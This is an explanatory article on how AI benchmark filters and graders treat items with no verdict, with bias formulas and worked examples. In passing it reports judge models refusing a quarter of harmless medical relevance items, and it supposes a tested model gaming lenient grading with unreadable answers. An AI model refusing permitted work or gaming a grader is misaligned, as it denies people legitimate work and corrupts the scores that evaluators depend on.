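# Dropping or Keeping Undecided Items: Fail-Closed and Fail-Open Filters in AI Benchmarks

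## What a benchmark filter does, and what happens when it cannot decide

A benchmark is a standard test that researchers use to compare AI models. It consists of a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the results. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to land surveying, where a "bench mark" was a groove that supported a levelling rod and gave surveyors a fixed point for measuring heights. AI developers use benchmarks to follow a model's progress and to market it, and the European Union's AI Act draws on them to classify general-purpose models that pose systemic risks.

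A benchmark is made up of items, such as multiple-choice questions, programming tasks with their tests, or transcripts of an AI agent's work that a model has to assess. The usual score is the share of items that a model gets right, and the denominator is the number of items. Grading is easy when only one string of characters is correct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score. For free-form answers, a benchmark's builder may use a judge, a language model that grades answers or assesses items, as 17.1% of the reviewed benchmarks did. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), for example, sixteen models serve as judges. Each reads the record of a coding agent's session and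 rates the severity of a given kind of failure from 1 to 10.

Judges also make errors. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) ran a judge repeatedly on the same database-migration items at temperature 0, the least random setting, and its verdict changed on 16.2% of them.

### Why builders filter items, and what a filter can return

Benchmark builders take candidate items from human exams and older benchmarks, write them by hand, or generate them with language models. A fair number turn out to be unusable. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) sorts the bad items into four kinds: the answer key is wrong, the grading procedure is faulty, the question has several defensible answers, or the item requires some skill other than the intended one. *VerifierBench* (2026) excluded 45 tasks from older benchmarks, including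 examples of most of these kinds. In five, the answer key contradicted the task's published rules. In 35 others, all from the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, the grading software counted skipped tests as passed.

An item can also be well formed and still make a poor test. The question and its answer may have been online for years, so a model could have learned them in training. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for checking multiple-choice benchmarks, flags such contamination, along with shortcuts in the answer options and flaws in the writing. Artificial scenarios may also not resemble anything that happens in practice. To build its transcripts, Apollo Research had a model insert failures into real coding sessions, then filtered out implausible results, such as transcripts containing a tool's reply to a call the agent never made.

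A filter is an automatic procedure (code, a model or a panel of models) that decides whether an item enters the benchmark. It is meant to keep sound items, which are answerable as stated and graded correctly, and remove the rest.

A filter might check a programming task that asks for a repair to a date-sorting function and comes with eight tests. The filter starts a clean computing environment, runs the task builder's own solution against the tests, and asks a judge whether the instructions mention everything the tests check. It accepts the task if the solution passes and the judge finds nothing missing from the instructions, and rejects it if the solution fails or the judge finds an omission. But if the environment runs out of memory during the fifth test, the run provides almost no information about the task, which may be perfectly good. The same is true if the judge refuses to answer.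 Refusals can be common. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one judge declined a quarter of the relevance items, while another declined none of the same prompts. An undecided item is one that the filter neither accepts nor rejects.

Some filters have a separate output for undecided items. The filter behind *PetroBench* (2026), a benchmark for petroleum engineering, computes quality scores for each candidate question and rejects, retains or flags it. Often, though, the code has only two outputs, and undecided items must be given one of them. *Empty Intersection* (2026) describes two verification routines that could return only yes or no, and both had reported a pass. When the study restricted them to rows of data that recorded actual observations, neither had any rows left to check. Under a three-valued rule, both results changed from "pass" to "undetermined".

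*Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (Xu, 2026) shows how recording only pass or fail can hide the fact that a check never ran. It studies a commercial agent that builds interactive software on request, with automatic checks on each build. The items here are builds rather than test questions, but the mechanism is the same. Some checks have to load the finished build in a browser. When the system considered a build unsafe to probe, it skipped those checks and recorded each one as a pass. Across four runs, this happened on 144 of 895 broken builds and 1 of 972 acceptable ones, so no such check could catch more than about 84% of the broken builds. Xu cautions that the four runs may share some builds and that all come from one deployment, so the rates may not hold elsewhere. The proposed remedy takes little effort either way, since it only requires recording whether each check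 fired, ran without firing, or did not run.

A three-valued record only postpones the choice, because the builder eventually has to publish a list that either includes or omits each undecided item. A fail-closed filter drops undecided items by default, and a fail-open filter keeps them. Human reviewers need such a rule too. *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026) had students write and review search questions as coursework, and dropped any question on which reviewers still disagreed after revision. The stated reason was that quality came before quantity, which is the usual argument for failing closed.

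### Where the terms come from

Both terms come from engineering. Designers can make an electric door bolt open when the power goes out (fail open) or stay shut (fail closed). A fire exit should fail open so that people can escape, while a strongroom should stay locked. A firewall, which restricts traffic between a protected network and the outside, can likewise let through either everything or nothing when it breaks down.

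The related word "fail-safe" is best avoided here. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, gives it two definitions and warns that they are "opposing design alternatives". It can mean that a system stays secure when it fails, or that its failure doesn't harm people or property, even if preventing that harm allows a security breach. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, gives only the second meaning in its entry for *fail safe*.

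The classic argument for failing closed comes from Saltzer and Schroeder. Their 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, sets out eight design principles for secure systems. One of them, which they credit to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, is fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Nobody gets access unless a rule grants it. Their first reason is that the designers of a large system will have thought too little about some of its objects, and it is safer to refuse access to those. Their second is that a fault in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse somebody who should have had access, and that person soon notices, whereas a fault in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to let somebody in, which "may go unnoticed in normal use".

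This reasoning does not carry over directly to benchmarks, which suffer both when a bad item gets in and when a good item is lost. Security engineers also recognize the second kind of harm. Shirey points out that a firewall usually has to let authorized traffic pass, and Saltzer and Schroeder count the denial of legitimate use among the three kinds of security violation. But refusal is tolerable in their setting because the person locked out complains and somebody restores the access. Nobody complains about a dropped test item, since it is missing from the published benchmark and users cannot tell that it ever existed unless the builder releases a list of discarded candidates.

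In the review by Bean and colleagues, for example, a language model screened 2,189 articles and cut them to 522 before any of the 29 expert reviewers began. On a sample of 50 articles that people had labelled, the screening reached an F1 score (a measure that reflects both wrongful exclusions and wrongful inclusions) of 84%. The reviewers could correct wrongful inclusions, and they removed a further 77 articles, but they had no chance to correct wrongful exclusions. The review acknowledges that the screening may have made undetected errors of this kind.

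The part of the 1975 argument that rests on detection seems to give little support to fail-closed filters, and may even count against them, because a bad item that gets in is at least public, and anyone who runs the benchmark can come across it. But the faults that *VerifierBench* lists went unnoticed in published benchmarks until somebody reviewed the recorded test output. The other part of the argument is stronger. An item with a wrong key produces a wrong grade for every model that answers it correctly, so it is reasonable to ask for some positive evidence before including an item.

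### Closed at which level?

Writers on evaluation use "closed" in at least three senses, which affect the score differently. Applied to an undecided item, it means that the builder drops the item, so the denominator shrinks by one. Applied to a grade, it means that a model's answer counts as a failure when the grader returns no usable verdict, so the denominator stays the same and the model loses a point. Applied to a run, it means that the whole evaluation halts.

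*CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write program-analysis tools, fails closed when grading. An unavailable judge cannot result in a pass, and the case goes to a limited recovery procedure. *Veritas* (2026) applies a similar rule to AI systems that write verifiers, which are programs that judge other programs' solutions. Its main measure of agreement counts a missing verdict as a wrong one. On Terminal-Bench, a system called pi had the best agreement on the candidates it judged (0.671), but it gave no verdict on 67 of 189, which brought its overall figure down to 0.048. This penalty is defensible because delivering a verdict is the task being tested. It is harder to defend when the benchmark's own grading system fails. *A Verifier Can Leak the Answer* (2026) objects that reporting a failure without having tested the requirement confuses "lack of capability with lack of evidence",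 and adds that reporting a success is worse. It recommends a separate outcome for cases that could not be tested.

Inspect, evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lets users set a threshold for errors in a run. In the example in UK AISI's *Errors and Limits*, the evaluation fails if more than 10% of samples have errors.

One pipeline can be closed at one of these levels and open at another. For example, a builder might have 100 candidate tasks, each asking for a program that strips scripts out of web pages. The filter accepts 85, rejects 10 and crashes on 5, and the builder drops those 5, so the pipeline is closed at the item level. A model then attempts the 85 tasks. To grade an answer, the checker opens the cleaned page in a browser and looks for a pop-up alert, which would mean that a script had survived. It confirms 51 successes and 30 failures. In the other 4 cases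 the browser never starts, no alert appears, and the checker records a pass, so grading is open. The model's published score is 55 out of 85, or 64.7%, where a closed rule for grades would have given 51 out of 85, or 60%. A run-level threshold would not catch the problem, because the checker recorded the four breakdowns as passes and left no errors to count. *VerifierBench* excluded a Terminal-Bench task, filter-js-from-html, for this same fault.

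There is also a reason to treat grades more strictly than items, since the model under test writes the answers that the grader reads. If an unreadable answer counted as a pass, a model could raise its score by producing unreadable answers. Such a model would resemble the intruder in the security literature much more than a badly written exam question does.

### What a filter can damage: validity

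Whether dropping or admitting an item does harm depends on what the score is for. Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion people draw from it. Bean and colleagues call this construct validity, a term from psychological testing, where the thing being measured, such as intelligence or reasoning, cannot be observed directly. On this view, a benchmark is valid or invalid only relative to a claim. They judge GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to be generally valid as a measure of skill at such problems, but are more doubtful when people treat the result as a measure of "logical reasoning".

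Three parts of validity matter for undecided items. One is coverage, which means that the items should represent the whole of the intended subject. A benchmark samples from a much larger set of possible items, and a lopsided sample misleads even when every item in it is sound. Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam that forbids calculators and therefore uses numbers that are easy to work with. Good results on it would not predict how well a model handles large numbers. A strict filter can produce the same kind of gap. *BenchMarker* flagged 70% of the questions in ARC, a set of school science questions, for at least one flaw, so dropping them all would leave less than a third of the original test. Undecided items pose a particular risk to coverage if the filter tends to crash on long or demanding tasks, because failing closed then removes the hardest part of the subject.

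The filter can also affect the accuracy of the score. The natural comparison is with the score the model would get on the target set, which is all the sound items in the candidate pool. Letting in unsound items or dropping sound ones can make the published score higher or lower than this, depending on which items they are.

The last is the ranking of models, which is all that many readers want from a benchmark. If a filter loses the hardest tasks and every model's score rises by five points, the order stays the same. The order changes when the lost items favour one model over another, and there is some evidence that this happens in practice. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) reports that, in the *BenchMarker* analysis, filtering out badly written questions changed model rankings more than random filtering did, so the smaller sample size alone does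 not explain the change. This does not establish that the new ranking is more correct. To check that, the same paper recommends repairing the questions while preserving coverage, then testing all the models again.

Of the 445 benchmarks in the review, 53.4% came with some evidence of validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Selecting items from a larger set by fixed rules, as a filter does, was part of the method in 46.2%. The review ends with a checklist for builders. It has no entry for undecided items, and two of its entries conflict when a filter cannot decide on an item. The first is to verify the quality of every item, which counts against admitting one whose check never finished. The second is to use items that represent the whole task space, which counts against dropping it.

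## Kinds of missing verdict, and how evaluation software counts them

Whether a builder can safely drop an undecided item depends largely on why the filter failed to decide. If a network outage interrupts the filter for ten minutes, the affected items are more or less arbitrary, and dropping them mainly makes the benchmark smaller. If the judge refuses to assess anything about infectious diseases, dropping the undecided items removes that topic from the benchmark. Statisticians call data missing not at random when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. In a benchmark, this happens when models would have scored unusually well or badly on the items that tend to go undecided.

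The same failures occur in grading, where a grade is missing if the grader reads a model's answer to an admitted item but returns no usable verdict. In both settings, verdicts go missing in six main ways.

| How the verdict goes missing | Usual source of the failure | Link with the item's content |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal: a model declines to answer | The judge, or the tested model if it refuses the task | Strong, because refusals cluster on sensitive subjects |
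| Unreadable output: a reply arrives, but the software finds no verdict in it | The judge or tested model, the wording of its instructions, or the software that reads the reply | Varies with the type of task |
| Crash or timeout | Usually the infrastructure, sometimes a demanding item or the tested model's own program | Weak for outages, strong for time and memory limits |
| Tie | The item, if it is truly borderline | Strong |
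| Stated uncertainty, such as "unclear" | The item or answer if it is ambiguous, otherwise the judge | Strong |
| Never examined | The infrastructure, the budget, or an earlier step that failed | Depends on the order of the work |

The cause of a missing verdict is often unclear from the run's log. A timeout, for example, can come from an overloaded server, an item that needs more time than the builder allowed, or a program written by the tested model that loops forever. Only the endless loop is clearly caused by the tested model.

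Even very simple code can produce ties. *JudgeSense* tested a rule that picks whichever of two passages shares more words with a search query, to make sure that no such shortcut could pass for real judgment. On 248 of 500 rows, the two passages tied and the rule gave no answer. The study had deliberately paired passages that a search engine scored alike, so the ties came from the items, not a fault in the code. A panel of judges can also tie if its votes split evenly.

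Stated uncertainty is easily lost because many evaluations don't let judges answer that they are unsure. The judges in *JudgeSense* had to choose from a short list of labels, but one replied "UNCLEAR" to four questions about whether a statement was true, and five judges gave that reply when rating summaries. *JudgeSense* counted these replies as malformed. That is reasonable when testing whether judges follow instructions, but someone filtering a benchmark would want to record them separately from malformed ones, since a judge's stated doubt may be the best available sign that an item is ambiguous.

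An item can also go unexamined without any obvious error. When *JudgeSense* sent items to a judge in batches of fifty through an agent program, one batch came back eight answers short. Accepting it would have matched every answer after the gap to the wrong item, so the study rejected the batch and sent it again. Two other judges stopped partway through a task when the prepaid credit ran out, one after 44 of 260 rows and the other after 170. For both, the study withheld its main measure on that task, the agreement lost through rewording, because the finished rows covered fewer than its minimum of 100 items. The credit ran out for reasons unrelated to the items' content, but if the file had been sorted by subject, the unexamined items would have been concentrated in the subjects listed last.

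### A judge that declined medical items

The clearest evidence on refusals comes from the main experiment in *JudgeSense*, which tested whether a judge gives the same verdict when a request is reworded. It used 880 items in four tasks. Judges had to mark 250 statements as true or false, rate 250 summaries for coherence from 1 to 5, choose the more relevant of two passages for 250 search queries, and choose the better of two chatbot responses in 130 cases. Each of 25 judges received every item in two wordings, twice per wording. The repeats show how often a judge disagrees with itself on an identical prompt. With this noise subtracted, rewording still reduced agreement on all four tasks, by an average of 3.4 percentage points on relevance and 18.1 on coherence.

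The relevance items came from TREC-COVID, a medical collection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 24.7% of them, Claude Opus 4.7 declined 5.1%, and the other 23 judges declined none. Sonnet and Opus declined nothing in the other three tasks. Since all the judges saw the same prompts, the refusals reflect the safety behaviour of these two judges rather than a defect in the items. A builder who used Sonnet to filter a mixed collection and dropped whatever it refused would have removed many of the medical items and no others.

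*JudgeSense* sorts every reply into one of three categories. A verdict is a reply that the software can match to a permitted label. A refusal is a reply that the company serving the model has flagged as declined, usually with no text. A malformed reply is any other complete reply that matches no label. Companies flag refusals with different codes, and the study had to list them all, because software that recognized only one company's code would count no refusals from other companies' models. A refusal written in ordinary prose without a flag counts as malformed, so the other 23 judges, all recorded with zero refusals, may have refused a few times.

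Separating refusals from malformed replies matters a great deal for Sonnet. Its 1,000 relevance calls produced 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed replies (these counts put refusals at 24.9%, slightly above the stated rate). Software that counted refusals as malformed replies would report that Sonnet failed to follow the answer format 41.7% of the time. Among the calls it did not refuse, the rate was 22.4%. That is still a serious failure, but a better prompt might fix it without reducing the refusals.

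The study keeps malformed replies in the denominator and counts them as disagreements, because the judge finished its response and is responsible for making it readable. It removes refusals from the denominator, because they contain no judgment to compare. Scoring a refusal as a disagreement would imply that the judge had reached two conflicting verdicts. Treating "refused" as another label would be worse, because a judge that refused every item would then score as perfectly consistent.

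Once refusals are removed, the judges are no longer compared on the same items. *JudgeSense* therefore repeated the comparison on the 187 of 250 relevance items that every judge had answered in both wordings. The estimates for the three Claude judges moved by no more than 0.008. This is good evidence that the missing items do not explain the differences between those judges, but it does not show what Sonnet would have decided on the items it refused. Refusals are also not independent of what the study was trying to measure, since a change of wording can itself make a judge refuse. The study therefore also gives worst-case bounds for Sonnet's agreement, of 0.486 and 0.746.

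Malformed replies made up 32.7% of Sonnet's replies to one wording in each pair and 12.2% of its replies to the other. The prompts were partly responsible, because two of the five relevance prompts ask for "A or B" without adding that the reply must contain nothing else. *JudgeSense* does not treat Sonnet's relevance result as evidence about sensitivity to wording.

### Unreadable answers differ from model to model

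Tested models also produce unreadable output, some far more often than others. Evaluation software usually looks for an answer by searching the output for a fixed pattern. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured how often this search fails, using 36 models and 15 existing tests. They told each model to end its response with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. On multiple-choice questions, the medium and large models nearly always complied. On open-ended mathematics, Llama-3 70B gave an unreadable answer more than 60% of the time and Qwen-3 32B about 20%.

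To find out how many of those answers were correct, they had another language model mark the full responses. Human annotators agreed with 97.5% of a sample of its marks. Unreadable answers had lowered Llama-3 70B's mathematics score by 29.0 percentage points and Qwen-3 32B's by 2.6. These figures suggest that nearly half of Llama's unreadable answers were correct, compared with roughly one in eight of Qwen's. Perhaps many of Qwen's responses had hit the length limit before reaching an answer.

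Any single rule for unreadable answers is therefore hard to defend. Counting them as wrong is close to fair for Qwen-3 32B but badly unfair to Llama-3 70B, at least if the score is meant to measure mathematics and not obedience to a format. Llama-3 70B fell by an average of 13 places out of 36 on the mathematics tests, almost entirely because of parsing. Better parsing would not have corrected every score in the study, though. On tests that ask a model to find an answer in a passage, Gemma-3 27B lost 28.7 points because the software failed to match its answers with the key, although it could read practically all of them.

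Leaving unreadable answers out of the denominator can distort a score even more. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. One task, on the root causes of software vulnerabilities, averages the score over readable answers only. Gemma-4 gave just two readable answers to its 1,000 questions, both correct, and so scored 100.0%. Counting the unreadable answers as wrong would have given it 0.2%. Gemma-4 scored 70.9% when the researchers reran the task with standardized settings and used a language model to read the answers, so neither earlier figure was a useful measure of its ability.

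That case is extreme, but the practice is not rare. Another of the eight benchmarks also dropped unreadable answers from a vulnerability-scoring task, which raised the scores of nine of the ten models. When Berriche and colleagues kept those answers in and gave them the worst possible mark, the nine models' scores fell by a median of 55.9 points. Only the computer-security part of MMLU, a general-knowledge test, had documentation that specified the denominator and code that matched it. For the other seven benchmarks, anyone reproducing a score had to work out the rule from the code or supply one.

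Some benchmark builders give a model several chances to produce a readable answer. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, ran two models five times on each question and used the first properly formatted answer from each. If neither model produced one in five attempts, Fiedler dropped the question. The mathematics set shrank from 1,351 questions to 1,290 and the engineering set from 969 to 963, while biology and law lost no questions. The 4.5% loss in mathematics is modest, but even with five attempts the losses were not random and fell on the subjects with the most calculation.

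### Parsers that turn a missing verdict into a decision

In all of these cases, the software registered that it had no answer. But a parser, the code that extracts the verdict from a reply, can also find a verdict that is not there. SecEval, one of the benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues audited, limits a model's answer to five tokens (short chunks of text). The service they used to reach GPT-5.4 accepts no limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed and returned error messages. The parser searched these messages for the letters of answer options and occasionally found the right one by accident. As a result, the failed requests were recorded as a score of 0.3% for the model, with no grades marked as missing. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

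The error can also raise a model's score. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, asked two small models trivia questions, objected to their answers, and had a judge grade their final answers. The judge was supposed to reply CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. The parser first checked whether the reply contained CORRECT. INCORRECT contains that word, so the parser counted every answer judged incorrect as correct. The first graded run recorded 190 correct, none incorrect, 10 retracted and none unclear.

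They caught the mistake because the totals were impossible. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters had every trivia answer marked correct, though they had read transcripts in which it was plainly wrong. They fixed the parser by matching whole words and looking for INCORRECT first. Those verdicts were misread, not missing, but the same parser would also have marked an answer correct when the judge replied that it could not tell whether the answer was CORRECT. That error would have been much harder to notice, because a handful of doubtful replies among hundreds does not produce an impossible total.

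After the repair, Aamir and Bin Adil kept RETRACTED and UNCLEAR separate from wrong answers. These verdicts mostly described a model that had abandoned its answer without choosing another, which Llama-3.2-1B did in 8.2% of cases and Qwen2.5-1.5B in 1.4%. The two models switched to a wrong answer about equally often (43.1% and 41.8%). Merging the categories would therefore have made Llama look considerably worse, while dropping the unclear cases would have hidden a sixfold difference in how often the models abandoned an answer. In one pilot case, however, the judge replied UNCLEAR only because the model had restated its answer in odd words, so the label does not always describe the answer.

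Parsers that insist on a decision deserve particular suspicion. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, studied whether judges become more lenient when told that low scores will lead to a model's retraining or shutdown. Each judge had to label a response SAFE or UNSAFE, and the parser had four ways of getting a label out of the reply:

1. It looked for either word on the verdict line, trying UNSAFE first, which avoids the substring error.
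2. If that failed, it tried variants such as "not safe".
3. If that failed too, it converted the judge's numerical score, with 1 or 2 meaning unsafe and 4 or 5 meaning safe.
4. It sent whatever remained to another language model, GPT-4o-mini, and asked for one label or the other.

The reported success rate was 100% over 18,240 judgments. With a last step like this one, a rate near 100% is almost guaranteed, and it does not show that every judge reached a decision. If a judge only copied out the form, with both words on the verdict line, the parser would record UNSAFE. If a reply gave a score of 3 and no clear label, GPT-4o-mini would supply the verdict, which would be recorded under the first judge's name. The detailed results are also hard to reconcile with full coverage, because for DeepSeek-R1-32B they list only 9 to 13 judgments in each group of 80 responses from the chatbot test MT-Bench.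 If the parser did resolve every reply it received, the other judgments must have been lost elsewhere in the pipeline, where they would not affect the parsing success rate.

### How Inspect counts missing grades

Inspect has unusually explicit rules for these situations. In UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, the scorer is the part of the program that grades an answer. It can return a score, raise an error if grading breaks down, or mark the sample (Inspect's word for an item in a run) as unscored if grading finishes without a verdict. Only samples with a score count toward the denominator.

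The documentation illustrates this with four samples:

- The model answers the first correctly, which is worth 1.
- It answers the second incorrectly, which is worth 0.
- On the third, the scorer raises an error.
- On the fourth, a grading model replies, but the scorer can find no grade in the reply.

The last two samples drop out, so accuracy is 1 out of 2, or 0.5. The log lists two scored samples and one unscored sample, and records the error separately. Someone who sees only the accuracy can't tell that half the samples were left out.

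Suppose the third sample had instead failed earlier, while the model was still working on the task. The user can tell Inspect to grade whatever the model had produced by then. If the scorer marks this partial work as incorrect, the sample counts in the denominator again and accuracy falls to 1 out of 3. This setting suits tests in which the model causes the crash, for example when an agent breaks its own working environment, but it does not help when the scorer fails.

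The tested model generally loses credit for its own failures but not for the grader's. If the tested model ignores the requested format, Inspect marks the answer incorrect. If the model returns nothing, or the scorer detects a refusal, the sample can get a separate "no answer" label, which is also worth 0 by default. If the grading model's reply is unreadable, the sample is unscored. Each record can include a reason code that shows whether the failure occurred in the tested model, the grading model or the rest of the scorer.

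This follows the same principle as *JudgeSense*, even though *JudgeSense* keeps a judge's unreadable reply in the denominator, because the judge there is the model under test, whereas in Inspect it is part of the measuring equipment. The two do differ on refusals by the model under test, which Inspect counts as 0 and *JudgeSense* removes from the denominator. This is probably because Inspect measures whether a model can do a task, and a model that refuses has not done it, while *JudgeSense* measures whether a judge is consistent, which a refusal does not contradict.

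Faults in the items themselves are harder to place in this scheme. Inspect raises an error if a multiple-choice sample has no options or the reference answer to a mathematics question is unusable, just as it does for a lost network connection. Retrying won't fix these items, although it may restore a connection, so a builder who assumes that every error is an infrastructure failure will overlook some broken items.

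By default, a single error stops the entire run. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* explains that the log keeps the samples completed up to that point and that the user can later run only the ones that failed. Stopping the run is the strictest response available, and it makes a missing grade impossible to overlook. But it is impractical for long runs on unreliable services, so users can set an error threshold instead. A refusal by the tested model does not count as an error unless the user chooses to count it as one, so a run can finish even if the model refuses every task.

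Users can also have Inspect retry a sample after an error, but UK AISI warns in the documentation that if a bug in an agent appears only with certain kinds of input, retries give those inputs extra chances of success that other inputs do not get. As an invented example, suppose that on one group of tasks an agent succeeds 40% of the time, gives a wrong answer 20% of the time and crashes the other 40%. If a crash counts as a failure, the agent scores 40%. Allowing one retry after a crash raises the score to 56%, and allowing three raises it to about 65%, although the agent is no better than before. The higher score would be fairer if the server caused the crashes, but inflated if the agent did. UK AISI advises users to check afterwards whether the retried samples have significantly different results from the rest.

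Whether a tested model gets a second attempt can depend on how its grader failed. If the connection to a grading model fails and the error triggers a retry, Inspect may run the whole sample again, including the tested model's answer. If the grader instead returns an unreadable reply, Inspect counts the grading as finished and does not retry.

An evaluation can appear complete even when grades are missing. Many evaluations run each sample several times and average the results. If one attempt is correct and the grader's reply to another is unreadable, Inspect's default average for the sample is 1.0, and the summary shows one scored sample and no unscored ones. UK AISI notes that the individual attempts still carry the original record. In agent tests, a sample may also hang every time the run is restarted. The user can tell Inspect to record such samples as errors and close the log, which will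 have the status "success" if nothing else is outstanding. An optional limit guards against closing a run this way when an outage has left most of its samples unfinished.

### Two other sets of rules

The software that Berriche and colleagues built for their audit keeps every question in the denominator. Like Inspect, it counts a tested model's unreadable answer as wrong, and it reports the rate of invalid responses next to the score. Inspect's basic scorers look for a pattern, while this software has a language model read every response, so an answer in an unexpected format can still count. The researchers justify this by noting that none of the eight benchmarks is meant to test formatting. In a benchmark that was, such as a test of following instructions, accepting unexpected formats would hide the errors being measured. The researchers also acknowledge that other choices are defensible.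 Still, the combination seems sensible for tests of knowledge, since it reduces the number of unreadable answers and then counts those that remain as wrong.

The testbed that Grynets and colleagues built at the software company EPAM makes finer distinctions. One of its applications translates database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL, one unit at a time, and checks each translation in a working PostgreSQL database. The program labels a unit ACCEPTED if it passes every available check. If a check breaks down because the infrastructure is unavailable, the program immediately stops work on that unit and labels it INCONCLUSIVE, which the documentation defines as "not a verdict on the SQL". If the translation is at fault, the program asks for up to two repairs and then moves to a stronger model, within a limit of five attempts and 900 seconds. It labels a unit that exhausts these limits FAILED.

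Two further labels cover untested units. UNSUPPORTED means that the program could not attempt the unit, and BLOCKED means that the program skipped it because one of its dependencies had failed. Blocked verdicts are not missing at random. A unit with more dependencies has more ways of being blocked, so dropping all blocked units would leave a sample with too many simple, isolated pieces of code. But scoring them as failures would count one mistake against a model several times.

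The weak point is the time limit, because a unit that runs out of time is marked FAILED rather than INCONCLUSIVE. That is fair if the model needed too many repairs, but less so if the server was slow that day. The testbed's rule for a quantity without data is to show "not measured", never a zero or an empty space. Grynets and colleagues describe this as a design rule that they have not evaluated. It would have helped users of SecEval, where 2,189 failed requests appeared as a score.

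### Tasks that an evaluator cannot run

Evaluators sometimes remove items before a run begins because the infrastructure regularly fails on them. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks, drawn from problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to repair the code, and the evaluator runs the project's own tests to check the repair. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group uses only 484 of the tasks because the other 16 do not run reliably on its computers. For instance, some have tests that need internet access, and others specify incompatible software versions.

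AI developers have often done the same, though with different numbers of tasks. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the two models' published scores cover different sets of tasks. For later models, Anthropic fixed the problems and ran all 500, which suggests that most of them came from the computing environment rather than the tasks.

Epoch AI is one of the few evaluators to estimate how much such an exclusion changes a score. GPT-5 Mini had scored 59.9% on all 500 tasks in a public ranking, and would have scored 59.8% without the 16. These figures imply that it solved about ten of the 16, roughly its usual rate. In principle, a model could gain 3.2 percentage points from the exclusion, scoring 100% instead of 96.8%, if it solved all 484 remaining tasks and none of the 16. Epoch AI considers this very unlikely, because models in the public ranking had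 already solved 11 of the 16 at least once.

The check covers only one model, but it is convincing because it uses results from another laboratory's computers on the tasks that Epoch AI could not run. The same worst case would be 4.6 points for the 23 tasks missing from GPT-5's run and 2.2 points for the 11 missing from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, enough to matter when leading models' scores are close. Epoch AI has also estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified contain errors. If that is right, the faulty tasks among those that run without trouble outnumber the tasks that Epoch AI had to leave out.

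## How each default biases the score

Epoch AI could estimate the effect of leaving out 16 tasks because someone else had already run a model on them. Most builders have no such results for their undecided items, but they can still work out what determines the size and direction of the error.

Assume for now that the filter is right whenever it reaches a verdict, so every accepted item is sound and every rejected item is flawed. The filter accepts a items and leaves u undecided, and a share p of the undecided items are sound. For a given model, let A be the mean score on the accepted items, S the mean score on the sound undecided items, and F the mean score on the flawed undecided items. The target set contains the a accepted items and the up sound undecided ones (u times p), so the model's score on it is

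T = (aA + upS) / (a + up)

A fail-closed filter drops all the undecided items, which leaves A as the published score. Subtracting T gives the error:

Fail-closed bias = A − T = [up / (a + up)] × (A − S)

When a filter drops sound items, the resulting bias equals the share of sound items dropped multiplied by the difference between the model's scores on the sound items kept and those dropped. If a filter drops a tenth of the sound items, and a model scores 20 points lower on those than on the rest, the published score is 2 points too high. If the dropped items are easier than the rest, the published score is too low.

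A fail-open filter admits all the undecided items, and the published score is the average over a + u items. The sound ones among them belong in the target set anyway, so the error comes only from the flawed ones:

Fail-open bias = [u(1 − p) / (a + u)] × (F − T)

The first factor is the share of flawed items in the published benchmark, and the second is the gap between the model's score on those items, F, and its score on the target set. F can take almost any value, because a wrong answer key pushes it towards zero and a test that passes nearly every program pushes it towards 100%. Audits have found both kinds of flaw in real benchmarks.

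The harm from dropping undecided items therefore depends on how hard the sound ones are, while the harm from admitting them depends on how the flawed ones are graded.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical benchmark, a filter accepts 700 of 1,000 candidate items, rejects 100 and leaves 200 undecided. Half of the undecided items are sound. A model scores 80% on the accepted items, 50% on the sound undecided items and 10% on the flawed undecided items. The sound undecided items are harder than the accepted ones, which could happen if the filter tends to time out on long tasks.

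The model gets 560 of the accepted items right and 50 of the 100 sound undecided ones, so its score on the target set is 610 out of 800, or 76.25%. Under fail-closed, the published score is 80%, which is 3.75 points too high. The formula gives the same error, since fail-closed drops one-eighth of the target set and the model scores 30 points lower on that part than on the rest. Under fail-open, the model also gets credit for 10 of the 100 flawed items, so its score is 620 out of 900, or 68.9%, which is 7.4 points too low.

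If the flawed items are instead too easy, and the model scores 95% on them rather than 10%, the fail-open score rises to 705 out of 900, or 78.3%, which is 2.1 points too high. A reader who knows only that some of the admitted items are flawed therefore can't tell whether the score is too high or too low.

The share of undecided items that are sound affects the bias just as much. The next table keeps the original scores of 80%, 50% and 10% and varies only that share.

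| Sound share of undecided items | Score on target set | Fail-closed bias (points) | Fail-open bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% | 0 | −15.6 |
| 25% | 78.0% | +2.0 | −11.3 |
| 50% | 76.25% | +3.75 | −7.4 |
| 75% | 74.7% | +5.3 | −3.6 |
| 100% | 73.3% | +6.7 | 0 |

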